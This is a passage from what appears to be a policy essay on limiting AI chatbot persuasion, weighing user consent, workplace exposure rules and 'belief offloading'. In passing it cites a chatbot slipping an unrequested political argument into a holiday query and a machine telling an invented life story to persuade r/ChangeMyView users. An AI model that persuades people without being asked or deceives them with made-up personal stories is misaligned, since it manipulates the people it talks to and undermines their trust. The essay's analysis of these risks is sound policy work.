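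Rules against fraud would be easier to defend, because fraud is one of the few kinds of speech that American governments may restrict for its content. This is another reason to design exposure limits to prevent loss of money rather than changes of opinion.

### When the listener has a choice

Workers often cannot avoid breathing the air in a factory without losing their jobs, and OSHA's benzene limit applies even to a worker who would accept more exposure for more pay. Workplace noise limits protect the bar staff at a loud concert but not the audience, who chose to attend. Most chatbot users are like the audience, since they start the conversation and can end it.

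How much that choice justifies depends on what the person chose. Someone who asks for help with a holiday and gets an unannounced argument about basic income has not agreed to hear it. The members of r/ChangeMyView wanted people to argue with them, but did not agree to hear a machine's invented life story. An employee who has to use a chatbot at work has little more choice than a factory worker, especially if the employer selects the model and its instructions.

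Even people who feel free may depend on the chatbot more than they realise. Guingrich and colleagues use the term "belief offloading" for cases in which a person adopts a belief because of an AI's output, acts on it and keeps it afterwards. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, goes to the upmarket supermarket it suggests and keeps shopping there. Because of that first answer, the newcomer gradually comes to seem, and to feel, part of a social set they would not otherwise have joined, even though they chose freely on every visit.

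The paper is a philosophical analysis with no experiment, and a friend's advice could have had the same result. A regulator that treated every belief someone owed to a chatbot as unfree would have to treat most of what people learn from teachers the same way. It could more sensibly ask whether the user requested the argument, knew whose interests it served and could leave without losing anything important. Children and people in a mental health crisis may need protection even when all three conditions are met.

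Consent also covers only the person who gives it. A voter can choose to discuss an election with a chatbot every evening, but people who never use one have to live with the election's result.
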